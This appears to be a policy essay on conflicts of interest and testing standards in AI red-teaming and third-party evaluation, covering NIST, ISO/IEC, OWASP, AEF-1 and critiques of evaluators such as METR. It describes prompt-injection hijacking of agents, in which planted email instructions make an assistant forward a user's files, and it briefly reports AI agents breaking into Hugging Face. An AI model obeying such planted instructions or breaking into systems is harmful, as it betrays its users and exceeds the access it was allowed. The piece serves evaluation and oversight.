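They also cite evidence from credit ratings that is relevant to a client that provides a fifth of a firm's revenue. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies in 2011. One agency was paid by the companies it rated, the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

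AI testing has no equivalent of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which can fine auditors or bar them from auditing public companies. CREST's complaints process comes closest, but it covers only firms that want its accreditation. The US rule that restricts what else auditors can sell to the companies they audit would be quicker to copy. Under a similar rule, a testing firm could not sell guardrails to a company whose system it was judging. This would restrict Gray Swan, Adversa AI and Enkrypt AI, which all sell both testing and guardrails. One reasonable objection is that the people who find a fault often know best how to block it. A compromise would let the testing firm sell the repair but require someone else to do the retest.

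### How much of this carries over to AI

Dust can be measured in a standard unit against a legal limit, and a repeat measurement ten days later should give a similar result. Some AI faults are almost as easy to re-check. If a firm reports that an agent obeyed hidden instructions in 12 out of 100 attempts, a second team can repeat the attempts on the same version and count again. But the main worry about a lenient tester is that faults will be missing from its report. If a second team finds a serious fault that the first did not report, the first may have been dishonest, careless or unlucky.

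Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme that could suit AI better than re-checks. In that scheme, whoever commissions the audit secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. A regulator or a large buyer could plant known weaknesses in a copy of a system before giving it to a testing firm. This would catch firms that hardly test at all, but it would be much less useful for harms that nobody knows how to plant, such as the slow effect of a chatbot on a confused user.

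Random assignment requires enough testers who can do the same work. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all doing standard measurements, and more of them volunteered than the researchers could use. A lottery among AI testers might assign a specialist in prompt injection to judge whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Separate lists for each subject would prevent this, but some would have only two or three testers, who would soon be assigned to the same developer again. Takeovers shorten the lists further, since few people would ask a subsidiary of OpenAI to judge models from OpenAI or a competitor such as Google.

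Testers also need time to understand a complicated system. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year when an auditor has to learn a client's books. Longer assignments would also make sense for testing an AI agent connected to a bank's internal software. The drawback is that tester and client get to know each other, though this matters less if the client can't end the assignment.

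Central payment would be the easiest part to adopt, because it doesn't depend on precise measurement or a large number of firms. Companies could pay into a fund run by a regulator, an insurer or a group of buyers, and the fund's managers would choose the tester and set the fee. (Non-profit evaluators funded by donations avoid depending on developers' money in another way.) The managers would have to know what a proper test costs. In Gujarat, a fee below the cost of the measurements was a sign that nobody had taken them. A low price is weaker evidence of a skipped test in AI, where an automated scan really is cheap, so the managers would need to specify how many hours of human work they expected.

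The fall in pollution may be the hardest result to reproduce in AI testing. Gujarat's regulator could shut a plant down, and plants responded according to how likely a shutdown was. In November, the House of Commons committee listed the lack of a legal power to stop a deployment among Britain's gaps. Without that power, a truthful report on an AI system would lead to changes in the system only if its buyers or insurers read it and cared.

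### Does reputation keep firms honest?

Defenders of the present arrangement reply that a firm that passes unsafe products will lose its reputation and then its clients. In related work in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in that market. They also think reputation works better where a few large firms dominate. But they add, citing recent American experience, that even very concentrated markets need a regulator to keep reporting reliable. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five biggest accounting firms in the world and had as much reputation to lose as any, but that did not prevent the scandal that destroyed it.

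A testing firm's behavior also depends on whose opinion it cares about. A developer in a hurry may value a tester known for leniency, and Gujarat's old system rewarded auditors for being lenient. An insurer or a hospital would value accuracy, but it may never see the report if the testing contract is confidential. In the illustration above, the firm's chance of exposure is only 5% largely because so few people would read its report.

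Reputation should work better for security faults that would hurt the client. A bank loses money if a stranger can get its chatbot to reveal account details, so it has good reason to avoid testers who miss such faults, though it may still want the testing to end. Webster and D'Angelo recall that adversarial tests were "the biggest blockers to shipping AI", especially at large companies. A customer who sees testing that way wants the worst faults found and then permission to launch.

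Open tools are easier to judge than confidential reports, because thousands of programmers can check whether a tool such as Promptfoo catches a new attack. Firms that sell reports could offer similar evidence, without naming clients, by publishing each year how many serious faults came to light after release in systems they had tested. These figures alone would make firms that test the most difficult systems look worse, so each firm would also need to say what kinds of system it had tested and for how long.

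## Written test standards and what they leave out

A hospital with red-team reports on two rival chatbots could compare them more easily if both testing firms had followed the same written method. Several official and volunteer bodies are trying to write one. None of their documents are mandatory, and most of the official ones cover evaluations other than red-teaming.

### What the early exercises had in common

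The six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared in 2024 had no shared method. Some expert teams tested for six or seven months before a release, while crowdworkers and members of the public had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. Only half of the published accounts included examples of the harmful output, and none gave the full cost. Every exercise revealed problems, but no developer cancelled a release as a result, and readers often couldn't tell whether the fixes had worked.

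Feffer and colleagues also sorted 104 research papers by the kind of risk they examined. They called a risk "dissentive" if people disagree about what counts as an instance of it, as with hate speech, and "consentive" if people agree it is never acceptable, as with leaking someone's private information. Of the papers, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks, 19 only with consentive ones, 14 with both and two with neither. They thought dissentive risks were getting too much attention. Their count shows that researchers who called their work red-teaming had not confined themselves to security, although many of the dissentive risks they studied were single bad answers, such as telling a user how to build a bomb.

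As a remedy, they offered a bank of questions for each stage of a test. Before the test, a team states which version of the model it will attack, which harm it is looking for, why that harm takes priority, and what blind spots its members may have. During the test, it records the time, computing power and access available. Afterwards, it states who will read the report, who will fix the problems and how anyone will know the fixes worked. Two teams could answer every question truthfully and still run tests that nobody could compare, but a reader could at least see how the tests differed.

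Participants from universities, government and industry at a December 2024 workshop at CSET similarly acknowledged that red-teaming had no best practices, according to CSET (2025). CSET followed up with recommendations on measurement, scope, transparency and incentives.

CSET suggests that a team testing a model's safeguards should also attack a version without them, to see what the safeguards contribute. It also proposes counting how many characters or words a tester has to change in a prompt before it gets through. The comparison is a good idea, and a standard could easily require it. The count is less convincing because a one-word change may take an expert a week to find.

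CSET also wants testers to examine whole systems, including the other services a model exchanges data with, and to repeat the tests as the system changes. Trial releases to small groups would show how ordinary users behave. To improve transparency, CSET recommends that a reputable standards body such as NIST collect and publish best practices. As incentives, it considers making developers liable for harm, or passing narrower laws that cover harm to particular groups, such as children.

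*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that the field still lacked a common method in February 2026. The review takes this finding from a report by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Sinha works, rather than making its own count, so the confirmation is weaker than it appears.

### NIST and its renamed centre

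NIST has since published several drafts on AI testing. Much of this work comes from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name changed because the US government has adopted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", although some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.

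Government staff write the drafts at public expense and anyone can comment on them, so nobody has to pay to take part. But the centre has close ties to the companies whose products it studies. NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. Its tasks include helping companies develop voluntary standards and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. Its national security evaluations of models are to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

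Four of NIST's drafts show where its attention has gone:

| Draft | Subject |
|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Managing the risk that people misuse a model, with appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse |
| AI 800-2 (January 2026) | Automated benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of test questions or tasks that software scores |
| AI 200-2 (August 2026) | A four-stage method for designing an assessment to suit a particular organisation |
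| SP 2400-801 (open for comment until 22 February 2027) | Measuring "uplift", or how much better people do a task with AI than without it |

None of the four is a general method for red-teaming. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* comes closest to a set of working instructions. A tester defines the objective, chooses benchmarks, runs them and reports the results. NIST concedes that such tests cannot meet every objective but says they are useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. It did not plan to publish the comments it received, so outsiders can't see who argued for a change or who succeeded.

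Politics is also narrowing the list of harms. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) lists among its tasks a revision of its AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide for organisations that build or use AI. The revision would remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. President Biden's definition of red-teaming included discriminatory output among the flaws to look for, and contestants at DEF CON won points for getting a model to spread false political information. Testers can still look for both problems, but they will find it harder to persuade a client to pay for the work if the best-known American framework no longer mentions them.

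Nobody checks whether testers follow NIST's documents. Government purchasing could change that, because NIST reports that its centre has agreed to support the evaluation of AI systems that federal agencies buy.

### A specification still in its early stages

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, are working on a document about red-teaming, which will be Part 7 of their 42119 series on testing AI. Their committee registered the project on 15 April 2025. DIN, the German standards institute, lists it as an approved work item (AWI), which is an early stage. Another part of the series, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, came out in November 2025 and gives an overview of AI testing.

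The published scope of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* covers definitions, how to identify risks and avenues of attack, how to plan and carry out a test, and how to report the findings. The guidance is meant to apply to all types of AI system. "Guidance" usually means recommendations, which a tester can choose not to follow without breaking the standard. The scope does not mention the tester's independence from the developer, but evaluators have written their own rules on this.

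Part 8 will also contain requirements. It covers AI systems that answer written prompts with text, and includes red-teaming among the ways to assess their quality and safety. Singapore proposed it, and Indiplomacy (2026) reports that the committee's April meeting in Singapore drew more than 250 experts and representatives from over 35 countries. Part 8 builds on Part 7 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*), and both are unfinished.

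National standards bodies fill the seats on these committees, and under ISO/IEC (2025) every member body interested in a subject has the right to take part. ISO does not pay the experts. Their employers usually cover their time and travel, which a large software company can afford more easily than a children's charity. The group drafting Part 7 is shared by ISO and IEC's committees on AI and software engineering. It plans to follow ISO and IEC's existing software testing standards where appropriate, so the result will probably be familiar to software testers but may not be to linguists and social workers.

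ISO does not inspect the people who use its standards. A buyer could write Part 7 into a contract, or a certification body could assess testing firms against it, but both need a finished text.

### Security volunteers and their guide

Testers who want written instructions today can use the *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*, which the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) published in January 2025, three months before the ISO/IEC project began. OWASP is a non-profit whose volunteers write free advice on securing software. A team following the guide examines the model, then the safeguards and other software around it, then the infrastructure it runs on, and finally how the working system interacts with people and other software agents.

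OWASP neither charges nor pays the volunteers who draft its guide, though companies sponsor its work on generative AI. A psychologist could volunteer as easily as a penetration tester, but people are more likely to do so if the guide helps them in their own job, and most of OWASP's audience works in software security. Any firm can say that it follows the guide, and OWASP does not check whether it does.

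### Ten governments and the tests they chose

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, finished its first guidance on best practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Staff from the institutes wrote the guidance at public expense. It is for "third-party evaluators", a term that covers even those who test for private firms.

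The guidance covers automated tests that somebody else has built. Evaluators should write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure, and choose a benchmark that measures it. They should inspect the questions by hand where they can, and consider whether the model might have seen them during training. If another AI model marks the answers, evaluators should compare its marks with human judgements on a representative sample. They should try to get the model's best performance, because a badly worded prompt can make a capable model look weak.

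Red-teaming is outside the scope of *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry. So are tests of agents, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise could not. The network says new evaluators will probably start with automated tests, which is a sensible reason to cover them first. It may publish guidance on the other methods later. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says agents will get particular attention next.

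The network warns that the decision to automate can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable", which means that evaluators drift towards testing whatever software can mark. Pessimists make the same prediction about exams, but here the network's ten governments are warning about the method they prefer.

### Standards for the hardest tests

The most demanding security tests, in which a red team imitates a very capable attacker, also lack a general standard. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes writing one among its possible projects, under the name "Specifications for top-tier AI security red-teaming". The specifications would cover AI systems and the infrastructure that supports them. More than 20 leaders and experts from companies, government and civil society ranked the projects. They placed this one second for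 cost-effectiveness, but not among the ten most important.

Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to frontier developers and governments, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. They disclose that the recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND, where several of the other authors work, gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to check whether the method favoured anyone with a stake.

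These precautions are better than silence, but they can't remove the conflict of interest. Few people know how to run such a test, and many of them sell that service. Excluding them from a committee would leave it with less experience to draw on, but including them lets sellers describe what buyers ought to want.

### An email assistant and a companion chatbot

Two hypothetical faults show what these documents would lead a tester to find. In the first, an assistant that reads and answers a user's email receives a stranger's message with hidden instructions, and it obeys them and forwards the user's private files. In the second, a fifteen-year-old talks every night to a companion chatbot, which acts as a friend. Over several months it encourages the teenager to rely on it and see less of other people, though no single message would alarm a reviewer.

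For the email assistant, a tester could start from CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. CAISI used AgentDojo, free software from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates settings such as an office and a bank. The agent receives an ordinary task and, while doing it, encounters an email or file containing a planted attack. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

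CAISI ran this test on an agent powered by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The strongest known attack worked 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to write new attacks for this model and tested them on the rest. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The model is obsolete, but testers can reuse the procedure, and CAISI has published its additions to the software. These include a scenario in which the agent sends all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, which is almost exactly the imaginary assistant's fault.

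Companion chatbots have no equivalent test standard. The nearest official guidance is NIST's 2024 *Generative AI Profile*, which lists "emotional entanglement" with AI systems as a risk. It gives testers a reason to check for dependence, but doesn't specify how many weeks to test or what result would count as a failure.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which announces draft AI 200-2, offers a way to design studies of a system's real-world effects. Testers could use it to study users' dependence on the system. But the organisation chooses the objectives, and a company that earns more when people talk for longer has little reason to include dependence.

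Academic proposals go further. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to ask whether a system could work against its users' interests, and to consider at the design stage how people might come to rely on it too much. Such a red team could question the companion chatbot before anyone built it. Sinha and colleagues advise consulting psychologists, which would also help. No standards body has adopted either proposal.

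| Document | Hijacked email assistant | Teenager's dependence on a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI on agent hijacking | Scenarios, software and a rule for scoring | Outside its subject |
| OWASP's guide | A central concern | Could come under the system's interactions with people |
| ISO/IEC, Part 7 (scope only) | Covers avenues of attack | Covers identifying risks, but names no particular harm |
| NIST's 2024 profile | Names the risk | Names the risk |
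| NIST, draft AI 200-2 | Testers could design a study | Testers could design a study, if the organisation wants one |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Test the whole system | Ask about over-reliance at the design stage |

### How far the pattern holds

The comparison largely supports the claim that standards favour harms that are discrete, repeatable and familiar to security staff. Both harms appear on official lists of risks, but only the email fault has a tested procedure. Clients who want a quick result at a predictable price will tend to buy the test that already exists. Security exams have a similar gap.

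Familiarity to security staff only partly explains which tests have written standards. Uplift is hard to measure because a researcher may have to recruit people, give some of them an AI model and compare what each group can do, which is closer to a psychology experiment than to a penetration test. NIST still wrote a draft on it, presumably because its centre's mandate gives priority to weapons and cyberattacks. Dependence is also hard to measure, but no powerful drafting body has made it a comparable priority.

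A tester could make part of the problem repeatable to test by scripting a hundred conversations in which a simulated teenager says it's time to go out with friends, then counting how often the chatbot tries to prolong the chat. Such a test would be cheap and would catch some bad products. It would miss a chatbot that never tries to prolong a chat but is so constantly available and agreeable that the teenager stops wanting to leave. If the count became the standard, developers could improve their scores without reducing this dependence. Researchers would have to follow real teenagers for months, with their consent and their parents', to find out what happens to them.

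### Why testers need shared methods anyway

Defenders of standards reply that, without shared methods, nobody can compare results or challenge them. Suppose an attack on the email assistant works one time in ten. A firm that tries it once per task reports a success rate of 10%. Another firm tries it up to 25 times per task and counts a success if any attempt works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 25 fail is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, so this firm reports 93% for the same assistant, and both figures are accurate.

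CAISI found a smaller effect of this kind in a real model. Across five tasks that an attacker might set a hijacked agent, the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% after 25. The average also hid large differences between tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Such results would be much easier to interpret if a standard required testers to state the number of attempts and report each task separately.

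*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when a success rate from red-teaming can count as a measurement of a system's safety. Even if two firms used the same prompts, number of attempts and scoring software and got identical scores, those scores could measure the wrong harm.

There is a stronger case that written standards make results easier to challenge. When a tester and a developer disagree about a finding, they can debate the written method as well as the tester's qualifications, and an outsider can repeat the test. Feffer and colleagues had doubts about red-teaming but concluded that it needed more top-down guidance and requirements. They also noted that in every case they examined, red-teaming had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, so a standard that replaced it with benchmarks would probably miss some of that behaviour.

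CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% suggests that a standard should leave testers free to invent their own attacks. A fixed list of attacks makes scores comparable, but developers soon block the attacks on it. A better standard would specify what testers have to report, including their time, access, number of attempts and scoring method. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute proposes something similar for evaluations in general. Evaluators would explain their purpose and methods openly but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or break through a model's safeguards.

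Feffer and colleagues would add a section to test reports on the important risks that a team knowingly did not test. This would take almost no extra work, and a team could list users' dependence on the companion chatbot without first working out how to measure it. A parent or school reading a report that found no problems with the chatbot would then learn that nobody had tested for dependence.

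## AEF-1 and the independence rules that evaluators wrote

An evaluator can fully report a test's methods and gaps while hoping to work for the developer next year. Neither CREST nor ISO/IEC has solved this problem, so some evaluators have written independence rules themselves. On 4 December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, released AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). Almost a year later the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman published two essays within a week, arguing that the Forum's members are too close to the AI industry and that their rules don't reveal this.

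### The people who wrote the rules

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco, founded the Forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The invitation to the public launch in San Diego, Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from RAND and three smaller organisations. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, SecureBio tests models for abilities that could help someone cause biological harm, and AVERI is a research institute for AI verification and evaluation. Another speaker, Conrad Stosz, had been acting director of the US government's AI testing centre and now heads governance at Transluce. The Forum's members also include the Center for Democracy and Technology, which co-published *Going pro?*

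According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), its staff contributed to AEF-1. SecureBio also helped to develop it. The Forum's open letter in September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), linked to work by METR, SecureBio and Transluce as examples of early adoption. The people who write a code normally follow it first, but AEF-1 has had little testing so far among evaluators who did not help to develop it.

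### What AEF-1 requires

Under Section 2.2 of AEF-1, an evaluator must be able to say that the developer (the "system provider") "did not exercise organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. As SecureBio applies the rule, paying for a test does not count as control. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others. It discloses which arrangement applied and refuses any payment that depends on the results. Under a stricter definition, an evaluator with a contract is a second party. AEF-1 uses "third party" more broadly and bases independence on how far the developer controls the evaluator and how much the evaluator discloses.

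Section 2.4 handles conflicts of interest through disclosure. The evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". The required disclosures include the evaluator's ownership, including any shares a competitor of the developer holds in it, and whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

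Other parts of the standard cover access, freedom of analysis, openness about methods, and sensitive information. SecureBio, which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release, has published an account of how it meets each part.

| Part of AEF-1 | What SecureBio does | What readers still have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | Tests versions close to the one due for release; asks for versions without safety filters; states publicly when its access was too limited | That the released model behaves like the tested one |
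| Conflicts of interest | Discloses funding and other ties; accepts no control by a developer | That any tie it left out was irrelevant |
| Freedom of analysis | Chooses the methods and writes its own conclusions; shows developers the report before publication | That hope of another invitation did not soften the wording |
| Methods and results | Lists the evaluations, tools, settings and length of access | That the evaluations it chose cover the harms that matter |
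| Sensitive information | Withholds hazardous details and protected intellectual property; does not let developers remove unfavourable findings; states whether the gaps affect its conclusions | That what it withheld really was hazardous or protected |

SecureBio also keeps some test tasks entirely private, which AEF-1 apparently does not require. This lets it check whether a model does suspiciously well on the tasks that outsiders have seen. The practice protects the quality of a test more than its independence. An evaluator could follow every rule on conflicts of interest and still run a test that developers had already learned to pass.

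Freedom of analysis has been harder to secure in practice. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October 2026 review of one of its risk reports (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. An unused veto can still affect what reviewers write, and readers can judge that risk only because METR told them about the veto.

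### How a completed checklist reads

AEF-1 includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results, as METR did in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which assessed OpenAI among others. Some items, such as the one on employment, call for a short answer. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that the answer to that item was "No" in METR's later assessment of Anthropic.

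The short answers make reports easy to compare and commit the evaluator to a statement that someone else can check, but they also make it easy to give an accurate answer that leaves something out. For example, Tom Cunningham, who is credited in the *Frontier Risk Report*, had recently left OpenAI, one of the assessed companies, for METR. Because he no longer worked for OpenAI, he did not have to be listed under simultaneous employment, and Bak-Coleman found no mention of his earlier job in the checklist.

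An evaluator that broke AEF-1's rules would probably face only embarrassment. SecureBio mentions no inspector or penalty in its account of the standard, and the AI Evaluator Forum wrote in its September letter that conditions of this kind should be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced". CREST, by contrast, can act against a firm it has accredited. Outsiders can still publicize violations of AEF-1. Bak-Coleman found most of his examples without needing permission, by comparing evaluators' reports with personal websites and company announcements.

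### Checking the loopholes against the text

Bak-Coleman begins his second essay with a hypothetical evaluator who co-founded an AI company with his sister. The evaluator gives her his shares and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The father has also been invited to invest in the company. While the evaluator is assessing the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

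He is right about employment. The word "simultaneously" excludes a job that ended last month, a finished consultancy and an offer not yet accepted. Conflict rules elsewhere normally cover a fixed period before the work. *PNAS*, a scientific journal, counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission. A similar period in AEF-1 would cover Cunningham's move. It would also cover Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion risks and contributed to its published safety report on GPT-4o, then co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the same model.

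However, section 2.4 also requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts in general, and a pending job offer from the company under evaluation is plainly relevant. An honest evaluator who read the whole standard would mention it. The gap is in the specific questions more than in the principle. It still matters because the general duty lets the person with the conflict decide what is relevant, which specific questions are meant to prevent.

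Bak-Coleman gives the example of an evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The answer on simultaneous employment was still "No", because the question does not cover job talks. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so METR told readers more than the question required. A less scrupulous organization could have answered "No" and left out the talks. Disclosure is only a partial remedy because it does not remove the conflict, and some readers will think that a person in job talks should have left the project.

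The objection about competitors also holds. Section 2.2 rules out control by the company whose system is under evaluation, but a rival could control the evaluator without breaking that clause. The evaluator would only have to disclose the rival's shares. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an outside assessor in November 2026 and Anthropic had invested in in April 2025. The example is weaker than the objection, because an investment doesn't necessarily give control, and Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any. He prefers the rule that two American heart associations use for medical guidelines, which lets a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An evaluation team could copy this by letting such a person run tests but not write the conclusions.

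Family and friends are harder to cover. A rule that names spouses and children would miss the invented evaluator's sister, who received his shares, and no list can include every friend or former colleague whose opinion an evaluator values. In a field this small, a full list might also be so long that readers would ignore it. It would be better to ask evaluators whether they are close to anyone who stands to gain or lose from the result.

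Evaluators can't remove the lure of future access by behaving well, because developers decide whom to invite back. An evaluator can disclose that it hopes to return, but every evaluator hopes to, so readers learn nothing from the disclosure. Only the developer, or a law that binds the developer, can remove this pressure. Bak-Coleman is right that AEF-1 leaves it in place, but a code for evaluators could hardly remove it.

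His last objection is that AEF-1 lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Section 2.2 would cover a donor only if the money gave the developer itself control. A donor who owns shares in a developer and pays an evaluator's salaries is not the developer, but gains if the evaluator's report raises the share price. The general duty in section 2.4 might cover such a donor, but evaluators may not know what their donors own. This omission matters more than the one about employment because donors pay for much of the work.

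### Shared donors and shared staff

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a network around the Forum in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donations and careers can do the most good. Part of the movement has concentrated on the risk of an AI catastrophe. Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, a researcher at CSET and a programme director at Longview Philanthropy, an effective altruist charity. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, had been a founding adviser to Transluce.

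These careers show that the evaluators know one another, but not that any of them softened a finding. Bak-Coleman agrees, and argues that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions. He reasonably asks how the public would react if oil companies' investors funded a charity that then funded the body inspecting the oil companies. His chart of the connections needs to be read with care, since he built it with extensive help from AI and invites readers to report mistakes. He makes an exception for a few members, including the Center for Democracy and Technology.

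*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a narrower case about one evaluator. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a firm would generally have a conflict of interest in auditing it. The essay also examines METR's financial links to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Coefficient funded the organisation from which METR split off. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut that tie, but adds that $10 million of its recent funding came from a RAND programme that Coefficient had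 funded.

Donors who fear an AI catastrophe may prefer alarming reports to gentle ones, the opposite of what an investor would want. Their effect on which risks get tested is more predictable. Even if every evaluator reports honestly, donors influence which evaluators exist, and those who worry about losing control of AI or about engineered viruses will fund people who test for those risks. Someone who wants to study whether a chatbot gives worse advice in dialect has to find a different donor. Still, the Forum's members don't work only on catastrophic risks. The Transluce report that Hewitt co-wrote, for example, was about how AI models behave with users' mental health.

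### What the evaluators say for themselves

People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first essay by pointing him to AEF-1, which became the subject of his second, published on 3 December. Neither the Forum nor Transluce seems to have replied publicly to the second essay, so any account of their position has to rely mostly on the policies they already had.

METR's conflict policy is broader than the checklist. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and what the people concerned contributed. They then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read all this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This test has no time limit, and it covers friendships and talks about jobs as well as shareholdings. METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. The drawback is that METR's own staff judge how the outsider would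 react. Bak-Coleman applies the same test to the whole network of evaluators and doubts that the public would trust that network.

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and takes no donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It names many of its donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute, a wider range than Bak-Coleman's circle implies. But his concern is investors, and the ban on employee donations does not cover them. METR also thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for recommending grants to it. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter article, reports that one of that fund's backers, Jaan Tallinn, led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Readers have to compare the article with METR's donor list to see the connection, and a checklist question about donors'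 stakes in AI companies would make that unnecessary.

METR does accept free tokens, the units by which developers charge for the use of their models. Gyges regards these as payment. When METR uses them to test the donor's own model, they are closer to access than to income, because nobody can test a model without running it. But METR also uses them for its wider research and engineering, where they replace money it would otherwise have to raise.

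Former employees of AI companies have expertise that evaluators need, but some still own shares in those companies that they would rather not have. Beth Barnes of METR has explained that OpenAI gave her only occasional chances to sell hers and did not let her donate them. In 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of any OpenAI equity. Such a pledge removes most of the personal gain from a favourable report, but readers still need to know about it. Developers have begun to set their own rules on evaluators' shareholdings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

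FAR.AI, another research non-profit, sets a numerical limit where AEF-1 relies on judgement. Its *We are committed to transparency* caps income from for-profit AI developers at 10% of annual revenue. For the imaginary firm that tested a medical chatbot, cutting the client's share of revenue from a fifth to a tenth would halve the expected cost of a harsh report to £180,000, only slightly more than the £150,000 for a soft one. Anyone with the accounts can check whether an organisation has kept to such a cap, though the cap does not remove the financial penalty for honesty.

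### The attack from Washington

In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios in September that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies. Critics had also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators of the incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

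Some of these facts could have come from Bak-Coleman's essays, but he wants evaluators with fewer ties to the industry, while the White House, by Curi's account, favours letting the industry find ways to police itself. That would give the work to the people with the closest ties. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review one another's models, which would make every reviewer a competitor. Contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients and depend on those clients for their income.

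The complaint about effective altruism also mixes up which dangers evaluators study with whether their measurements are accurate. Evaluators from the same movement may worry about the same dangers and neglect others, which is a reason to want evaluators from elsewhere too. But their shared movement is little evidence that a particular measurement is wrong. Bak-Coleman calls predictions that AI will destroy humanity "crank claims", so he objects to the movement's ideas as well as its money. His points about the wording of AEF-1 hold whether or not those predictions are right.

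AI companies and safety officials replied to the critics that the field has always been small, and that people from frontier laboratories are well suited to judge what models can do. Both points are true, but most occupations say the same when outsiders object to their members judging one another. Evaluators can fairly easily show the specialised knowledge that Wilensky looked for in a profession, but their friendships, donors and former employers cast doubt on whether they meet his other criterion, the service ideal.

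### Self-regulation or a small circle

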